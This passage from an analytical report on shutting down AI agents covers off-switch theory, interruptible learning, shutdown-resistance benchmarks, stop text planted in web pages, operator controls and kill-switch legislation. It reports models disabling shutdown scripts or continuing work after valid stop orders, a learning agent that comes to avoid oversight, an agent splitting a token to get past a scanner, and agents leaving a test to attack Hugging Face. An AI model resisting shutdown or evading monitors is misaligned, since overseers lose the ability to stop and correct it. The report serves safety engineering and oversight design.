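0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent gives the action a probability p of being good, with p at least one half, waiting beats acting only when e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the agent's own chance of being wrong, it defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it expects to make. An agent that is 99% confident bypasses anyone who errs in more than 1% of decisions.

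Sometimes an agent is right not to accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. The danger for a developer is an agent that is confident but mistaken, and ignores the developer's attempt to shut it down as the car would ignore the toddler's.

The agent's incentive to wait for approval also depends on which kind of mistake the person makes. If the person allows a bad action with probability a and refuses a good one with probability r, waiting is worth 6(1 − r) − 4a. When r is zero, this never falls below 2, the value of acting without waiting. A developer who approves everything therefore gives the agent no reason to bypass the prompt, though the company then has no protection. Needless refusals do give the agent a reason. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers let a clearly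 dangerous command through about 86% of the time. If a is 0.86, waiting beats acting only if the person refuses fewer than about 9% of good actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. The testers' record with dangerous commands suggests that real reviewers may not err this way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the further condition that the person knows the action's value and the agent doesn't. A developer reviewing a thousand lines of new code often doesn't know that value either.

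In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Making the agent as unsure as possible is therefore not a solution.

The argument also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. With another source, the agent might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself whether to stop. Soares and colleagues give an example in which uncertainty doesn't help. If designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to achieve the objective and not about whether the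 designers chose the right one.

### When stops become training data

An outside switch can also change what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that learn by trial and error while people interrupt them. Off-policy methods can learn the value of one way of acting while following another. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, these methods can still learn the best policy for their reward, as if nobody had interfered, provided the interruptions stay within some limits on frequency.

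Q-learning is the standard off-policy method, and Sarsa is its closest on-policy relative. Both keep an estimate Q of how much reward each action leads to. After an action that earns reward r, they move its estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q among the next actions available)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the next action the agent actually takes)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, set to 1 in this example. Suppose an agent can run its tests on a shared server, where finishing is worth 10, or on an unmonitored laptop, where it is worth 8. Staff halt half the server runs for maintenance, and a halted run earns nothing. Sarsa includes the forced halts in its estimate, so it values the server at 5 and learns to prefer the laptop. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action, so it values the server at 10 and keeps using it. The frequency of interruptions matters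 because if staff halted every server run, Q-learning might never learn what finishing there is worth.

The Sarsa agent learned to avoid oversight, though nobody rewarded it for doing so, because it got better results where people didn't interrupt it. Q-learning avoids this problem by ignoring interruptions, but it then learns nothing from a justified stop. In the off-switch game, the agent treats a stop as evidence that its action was bad.

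Developers usually train language models with methods that learn from the model's own recent attempts, so these methods are closer to Sarsa in this respect. If a developer fine-tunes an agent on logs that count stopped runs as failures, the agent may learn to avoid situations where people stop it. Discarding the stopped runs may not solve this. If the developer scores the agent by its average result over the remaining runs, the agent can raise that average by getting itself stopped whenever things go badly, much like the agent that built an arm to press its own button.

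### Ranking the objectives

Nayebi's 2025 design gives the agent several separate objectives and ranks them. If deference to people ranks above the task, no amount of task reward can make up for disobeying them. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, describe the design as provable over a limited number of steps (a finite horizon).

A strict ranking might help because a weighted sum lets the agent trade a small risk of blocking a stop order for progress on its task. Suppose the agent loses 100 points for blocking a stop order and can gain at most 1 point from its task. It would still accept a 0.4% risk of blocking the order to gain half a point, because the expected loss is only 0.4 points. A ranking that puts accepting stop orders above the task forbids this trade, however large the gain. Mathematicians call such utilities non-Archimedean, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,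 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names them in its title among the requirements for safe AI.

If deference has strict priority, so that even the smallest improvement in it outranks the whole task, the agent may never start work, because it can always check the stop path once more. Soares and colleagues warned of an agent that wastes resources repeatedly verifying that it can shut down. Treating small differences as ties would avoid this, but the designer would then have to decide how much risk counts as small.

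A ranking also depends on how accurately the agent measures the top objective, and in a trained model that measure would be learned. If it wrongly scored a disobedient action slightly higher than an obedient one, an agent following the ranking would take the disobedient action regardless of the lower objectives. A proof that covers a limited number of steps also fits the company's agent poorly, because the nightly job can restart the agent indefinitely.

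### Tests on language models

None of these theories shows what current models do when told to stop. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Some models disabled the script and kept working. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable of the thirteen models resisted in about nine runs out of ten. Telling them to comply nearly eliminated the resistance in two of them, but not in Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models, as did explaining the reason for the shutdown. Thorstad also objects that Palisade's result comes from one task in one study, and that no model was doing anything harmful.

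In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They inserted a stop request at some point in recordings of agents at work and noted the model's next response. The request took six forms: a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. Each request carried a digital signature. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask a controller outside the agent to check the signature.

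The main experiment had 63,000 planned tests, covering seven models, 50 tasks from each of three sources, and ten insertion points. Two of the sources, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, are benchmarks of programming and command-line work, and the third, SWE-chat, contains real developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also sent unsigned requests, and planted stop requests inside files and query results that the model read.

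| Model | Stopped, SWE-bench, signed | Stopped, Terminal-Bench, signed | Stopped, SWE-chat, signed | Stopped, Terminal-Bench, unsigned | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
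| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 93.9% | 99.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% | 73.9% | 89.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% | 71.5% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues' headline rates look better than these. On Terminal-Bench, they report 11.7% non-compliance for Qwen, 8.5% for DeepSeek, 3.9% for Kimi and about 1% or less for the others. For signed requests, these rates count only responses in which the model postponed, refused or tried to continue its task. They exclude other replies that failed to stop, some of which were empty or badly formatted. Such replies aren't resistance, but they would still leave an operator in an emergency with an agent that hadn't stopped.

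The difference in counting also affects the comparison between signed and unsigned requests. Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench appears to rise from 0% to 23% without signatures, but the unsigned tests count every reply that isn't a stop as non-compliance. Its stop rate fell by less, from 93.9% to 77.0%. DeepSeek's stop rate was higher without signatures. Trouble with the reply format may explain part of this, since a fifth of DeepSeek's replies to signed requests neither stopped nor continued the work.

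On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious, and most of those replies came from Qwen. Other models gave finishing the task as their reason. After one budget warning, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed the request's signature.

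A model can also be too willing to stop. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, so anyone who could write to a file it read could probably have halted its work. The unsigned tests offered no way to check a request, but signatures would only partly solve this because a model may ignore them. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped for 99.7% of signed requests on Terminal-Bench but had the signature confirmed for only 6.9%. This is another reason to send stop orders to the controller instead of the model.

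ShutdownMod partly answers Thorstad's complaint about a single task, though its tasks are still ordinary software work with no prospect of catastrophe. It also records only the model's reply. Biyani and colleagues blocked any further commands, and a reply that accepts shutdown doesn't show that every process has ended. They didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent the shutdown request from being made. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two outside models rated the benchmark conversations as very likely to be tests, but gave the developers' sessions about the same scores as real use.

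Fable 5 never refused or postponed shutdown, or carried on working, in 3,000 Terminal-Bench tests, but these covered only 50 tasks. By the 3/n rule, it could still sometimes do so on almost 6% of similar tasks. The results also may not carry over to other models from the same company. In a smaller test with one unsigned request per task, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply on 44% of tasks and its Opus 5 on none.

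### Stopping an agent through text it reads

KILLBENCH, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests whether a website's owner can stop a malicious agent by putting text on a page. The owner cannot access the agent's harness or model, so the text has to persuade the model to halt. The benchmark contains 550 prompts for harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws. Lee and colleagues placed the text on the second page each agent visited and counted how often the agent halted immediately, excluding runs in which the model had already refused the task.

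An automated search produced the most successful text, AutoGuard, which halted agents 47.1% of the time on average. A hand-written command to stop was almost as effective, at 46.3%, while the rate for a legal warning was 22.6%. Results also depended heavily on the model, with an average rate across all the texts tested of 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4. Whoever runs a malicious agent can also instruct it to ignore such text. When the system prompt did this for Grok 4.3, the share of all runs that AutoGuard halted fell from 71% to 31%.

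These texts also stop agents that are doing harmless tasks. An agent using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of harmless tasks on ordinary pages, but 22.0% on pages with AutoGuard and 0.8% on pages with the hand-written command. Lee and colleagues made sure that the agent received the text, so the texts would probably stop agents less often on real websites. They also ran each combination only once.

Obeying a stop request found in a web page or file counts as a success in KILLBENCH and a failure in ShutdownMod. Both scoring rules are reasonable, since a website's owner wants to be able to stop a stranger's agent, and a company doesn't want strangers to stop its own agent. Unless a model can work out who wrote the text and whether that person has authority over it, improving on one test will tend to make it do worse on the other.

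### Whether each layer covers the other's failures

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a smarter agent may find gaps its designers missed. They would rather remove the reason to resist. OpenAI's model that split an access token to get past a scanner is a mild example of an agent looking for such gaps, although it was trying to finish a task, not avoid shutdown. A small control core has many possible gaps, such as a forgotten key or a process outside the container.

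Dobrin and Chmiel argue for making corrigibility a property of the deployment, so that people can halt the agent whatever its incentives are. The ShutdownMod results give them some support, because several widely used models sometimes kept going after a valid shutdown order, and nobody can rule this out for the next model by inspecting its parameters. Soares and colleagues' objection doesn't refute the argument, because a company that removes a model's reason to resist still can't prove it has.

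Using both layers is clearly better than using one, but they don't fail independently. Suppose the model fails to stop after 5% of orders. In 4.9% of cases it is just finishing its work, and in 0.1% it is trying to evade the stop. Suppose also that the controller misses something in 1% of ordinary cases, but in half of the cases where the agent is trying to evade it. The chance that both layers fail is

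0.049 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00049 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.001

A company that tested its controller only on ordinary cases would multiply 5% by 1% and estimate a joint failure rate of 0.05%, half the true figure. It would miss evasion, which makes up only one in fifty of the model's failures but half of the joint failures.

The company could reduce the total by training evasion out of the model or by closing the gaps that an evasive agent would use. If training made evasion ten times rarer, the total would fall to about 0.00054. If the company closed enough gaps that only a tenth of evasion attempts succeeded, it would fall to about 0.0006. The gains are similar, but closing gaps is much easier to check. Showing that the model evades fewer than one order in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without evasion, and an evasive model might behave well in all of them. Engineers can look for a gap such as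 an unlisted key without the model's cooperation.

The controller and the model's acceptance of shutdown compensate for different ordinary failures. The controller ends the model's process even if the model tries to delay shutdown by a minute to finish its task. A model that accepts shutdown can report a cloud machine that is missing from the controller's list of what to shut down. The company should let the model add items to that list but never remove any, so that a false report can waste time but can't protect a running process.

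Neither layer helps if nobody orders a stop. An agent that persuades the developer that everything is fine can pass every test in ShutdownMod and never trigger the controller. This is why Soares and colleagues include honesty towards people in their definition of corrigibility. The company's remaining protection is a fixed limit or a monitor that can request a stop without asking the developer first.

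## The operator's controls: who can stop, restart or change the core

A fixed limit can halt the company's agent at three in the morning, but a person has to decide whether to restart it. People also set the limit, hold the keys and install new versions of the gate. An attacker who impersonates one of them may be able to undo every protection in the core, so the core needs rules about whose commands it accepts.

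### Orders and confirmations

The operator needs a screen that shows every running agent, who started it, what it may do, when its lease expires and which of its actions are waiting for approval. This information should come from the gate, the operating system and the cloud provider rather than from the agent, which can misreport its state. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

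Four commands cover most of what the operator has to do.

| Command | Effect | Who can give it | How the core confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The gate refuses new actions, and the agent keeps its memory and keys | Any one authorised person | The gate refuses a test request |
| Stop | The controller runs the whole stop path | Any one authorised person | No surviving processes, and no new model calls in the provider's records |
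| Revoke | One credential stops working | Any one authorised person | The cloud service refuses the credential |
| Restart | The agent gets new credentials and a fresh session | Two authorised people | Both signatures cover the same version and the same permissions |

The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures on commands. Each signature should cover the agent's name, the command, the time and a unique serial number. Otherwise an attacker could save a genuine restart command and send it again after the next stop.

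The developer's signing key should not be on the machine where the agent runs. The agent uses the developer's account, so it might find the key there and forge one of the two signatures needed to restart it. A hardware key that signs only when somebody touches it would prevent this, as long as the key's own display shows them what they are about to sign.

Revoking a credential can also fail without anyone noticing. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a system that checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over one of the agent's components, the agent can still use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. If the company's gate similarly relies on stored approvals, a revoked agent may keep working until its approval expires.

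ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security software, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the result is plausible because people rarely use a shutdown function.

### One person to stop, two to restart

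A needless stop usually wastes some work, but a mistaken restart can put a dangerous agent back in action. Suppose the company authorises five people, and at night each has a 30% chance of answering an alert within five minutes. If any one of them can stop the agent, the chance of a stop in that time is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If two have to agree, it falls to 47%.

Requiring two signatures for a restart is worth the delay. If an attacker has a 1% chance each year of stealing any particular person's key, the chance of stealing at least one of the five keys is 4.9%, but the chance of stealing at least two is only 0.1%. Both figures assume that the thefts are independent. A breach of the system that issues the keys could expose all five at once, which would be another common-cause failure.

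Letting one person trigger the stop therefore makes its misuse about fifty times as likely as misuse of the restart. If a stop loses £20 of work for each of 500 agents, as assumed earlier, one malicious stop costs £10,000, and a resentful employee could repeat it every day until somebody withdrew the key. The damage could be far greater if other services depend on the agents. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch triggered "too aggressively or without clear standards" could cause disruption and economic harm.

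Requiring a second signature for stops would reduce this risk but slow the response to a real emergency. Making stops less harmful is usually better, for example by letting one person stop only the agents in their own department and by keeping a backup ready for essential services. The company could also let two other people withdraw the stopping rights of someone who abuses them.

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have the stop button for agents built into business software. Both can have one, because they control different things. The vendor can end inference for every customer, and the customer can revoke the agent's access to the customer's systems. Neither should be able to cancel the other's stop. Factories use a similar rule for machine repairs. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the power switch, and nobody can restart the machine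 until every worker has removed theirs.

Before signing a restart, the two people should know what caused the stop, whether the controller confirmed that everything had ended, and which version is about to run. If the second person signs only because the first has, the extra signature still protects against a stolen key but does little to prevent bad judgement.

### What people catch

People can't check every action of a fast agent. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each call can check 360 an hour, while an agent that makes two calls a second produces 7,200, enough work for 20 reviewers. If the gate sends only one call in a hundred to a person, that person still gets 72 an hour, or one every 50 seconds.

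Reviewers may also approve requests without reading them properly. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, where the right answer was known, only 13.6% of 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command (allowing for random variation, the true rate is plausibly between 11.5% and 15.7%). Each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment can't show whether people get better or worse with practice. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported is weaker evidence, because a careful reviewer would approve an even larger share if almost every request were harmless.

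A second reviewer would help less than one might hope. If two people each refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, at least one of them refuses

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

Matching the 89% that Anthropic's classifier blocked would take about 15 independent reviewers. Real reviewers wouldn't be independent, because a command that looks routine to one developer probably looks routine to others.

Reviewers who get advice from software may also rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In a simple flight simulation run by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out, while students without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. A developer who sees that a classifier has marked a command as safe may likewise check it less carefully. The company could hide the classifier's result until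 the developer has decided, although this would make reviews slower.

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to interrupting the agent. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Relying on interruption may be a sensible use of limited attention for mistakes that develop slowly. It offers no protection against a single command that deletes a database, because the deletion may finish before anyone can react.

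The company therefore has to choose carefully which actions need a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, make this choice. It suggests requiring approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending traffic out of the network or deleting critical records.

The company can also measure how well its developers review commands. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test the screeners. Similarly, the gate could occasionally show developers a dangerous command that it would block even if they approved it. If they approved most of these commands, the company would know not to rely on their approval as a safeguard.

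### The record

A log helps people find out what happened only if the agent can't change it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In its example, an agent that installs security updates has broad write access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, destroying evidence that investigators might need.

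In the company's system, the gate would send each entry to an append-only log, a store that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. A chain of hashes makes tampering visible. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash. Each entry's code also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is entry number i and hᵢ is its code. If someone changes entry 50, its code changes, and so does every later code. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate those codes, so a separate machine has to store the latest code at regular intervals. If it stores the code once a minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of the log without leaving evidence.

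Signatures show which component made each entry. The gate's key should be kept in the gate's process or, better, in a separate security chip, and the agent must have no access to it. A second signature from the operator, as in Dobrin and Chmiel's design, protects the log against an intruder who takes over the gate, but not against an operator who controls both keys. If customers or regulators also need to rely on the log, an outside organisation should store the regular codes.

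Even a perfect log proves only that the gate recorded a request at a certain time, not that the request was legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because the actions happen under the trusted agent's identity, the audit log looks normal, which delays detection.

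The log also omits actions that bypassed the gate. To find those, the company has to compare the log with records that the gate didn't produce, such as the cloud provider's list of requests. A deletion that appears in the provider's list but not in the log would show that the gate can be bypassed, but the data would already be gone.

### Changing the core

Every way of updating the core adds to the trusted computing base. The short program that holds the company's cloud credential may have no flaws at all, but anyone who can replace it can make it do something else. The company therefore also has to trust the people who approve changes, the computer that builds the program, the libraries it uses, and the account that installs it. If there are six such routes and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of taking over each one in a year, the chance of losing control of the program is

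1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

This is almost six times the 1% chance of a flaw that the earlier examples assumed for the program itself. Closing three of the routes would reduce the figure to about 3%, a bigger improvement than the company could get by proving the program correct.

For a coding agent, the most dangerous way to change its gate may be an ordinary git push. If the gate's source code is in a repository that the agent can change, and the hosting service automatically installs whatever is pushed there, the agent can rewrite the gate without attacking anything. The gate should be in a separate repository that the agent can't write to, and changes should need two signatures, as restarts do. The signatures should cover the finished program as well as its source code, because a compromised build computer could insert something that neither reviewer has seen. Two people can check for this by building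 the program separately and comparing the results.

A core that nobody can update would avoid these risks, but any flaw in it would be permanent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends ways to return an agent to a version known to behave well. But returning the gate to an earlier version could bring back a flaw the company had already fixed, so the core should treat it as a new change. The agent should also stay paused during any update, or its actions may go unchecked for a few seconds.

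In the TRITON attack of 2017, intruders exploited the update route of safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex devices, work separately from the plant's ordinary control system and shut down the process when conditions become dangerous, so they are close to an industrial version of a minimal core. The intruders reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers and installed malicious software through it. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

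The plant survived because its safety controllers failed closed. When some of them detected an inconsistency during an internal check in August 2017, they shut down the process, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. An earlier shutdown in June had not led to their discovery, and the plant had restarted while they still had access. This is a strong argument for finding the cause of a stop before restarting. The attack also shows the limits of independence, because the safety controllers were separate from the plant's control system but still connected to the workstation that could reprogram them.

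### Kill switches in chips

Putting a stop mechanism into the chips that run AI models would make it independent of the models' software. In August 2025, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued against this, calling built-in kill switches a gift to hackers and hostile states, and a single point of failure that would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them.

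Supporters of on-chip controls reply that these don't have to include a backdoor or a remote off switch. The Chip Security Act, which US senators proposed in May 2025 to prevent smuggling, focused on verifying the location of exported chips. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that much of the technology needed to govern chips was already in wide use. Nvidia's chips, for instance, run firmware that Nvidia has signed, so customers already depend on the company to protect its signing keys.

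Reber's objection is strongest against a switch that one outside organisation could use on everyone's chips. A thief with that organisation's key could stop thousands of data centres at once, including those running hospitals or defending against the thief. If chips had to renew a licence regularly, a long outage at the licensing service could have the same effect. The objection is much weaker if each data centre's owner holds the only key to a switch for its own machines. In September 2026, Nvidia itself launched Sentry, which IT Brew lists among hardware-level protections that aim to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries. Quarantining an agent doesn't require disabling the chip.

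### Laws and bills

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and interrupt it with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

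These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The company's coding agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require the stop button to be independent of the model.

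US lawmakers have proposed several bills specifically about stopping AI systems.

| Bill | Main requirement | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers must be able to limit or shut down their systems, and the government can order them to do so | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | A federal agency must develop standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents | Introduced in the House on 15 September 2026 |
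| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Advanced models must have a kill switch, which the companies control | An objection blocked fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | A separate bill with the same name, intended to keep people in control of complex AI systems | Introduced on 24 September 2026 |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, has the most detailed published text. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, offered by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do any of these. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would carry out the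 order and the government would have no direct control over the system. This avoids the single key that Reber warned about, but DW notes that it would still depend on private companies' cooperation.

A company that received an order would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Federal officials would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or other evidence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The sponsor's published draft contains no procedure for lifting an order or restarting a system other than reconsideration and court review.

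The draft also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It is dated 13 July, before either OpenAI or Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company in the same position could argue that the exclusion applied. Officials could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

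The draft bill doesn't require the stop to be independent of the model. If a system sabotages a shutdown order or hides its actions from a shutdown mechanism, the bill treats that as an incident to which the government can respond. It would therefore address interference after it happens, without requiring a design that prevents it. The required actions apply to the model and its users' access to it, so they wouldn't stop a nightly job or a cloud machine that an agent had started in a customer's account.

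The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the company's situation because it deals with agents inside an organisation's own network. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the standards. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor, wants organisations to be able to find every agent, verify who built it and cut off its access as soon as something looks wrong, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. Published accounts of this bill and the two Emergency Button bills mention no requirement for an independent stop, though NIST could include one.

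Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended rule could cover far more than dangerous systems, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act largely remove this concern for small developers, but a clinic that relies on a large company's model could still lose its software if that model is shut down.

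Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a different objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He fears that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline". The danger is real if a company can comply by showing that a shutdown function exists, but it would be smaller if the rules required regular drills against an agent that doesn't cooperate. Kiteworks' survey suggests that many organisations don't meet even a modest baseline, although most of them only use AI and the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover them.

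None of the four bills appears to have passed either chamber. The House had only a few days in September before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By mid-November, Gottheimer was campaigning for another bill, which would require government reviews of powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
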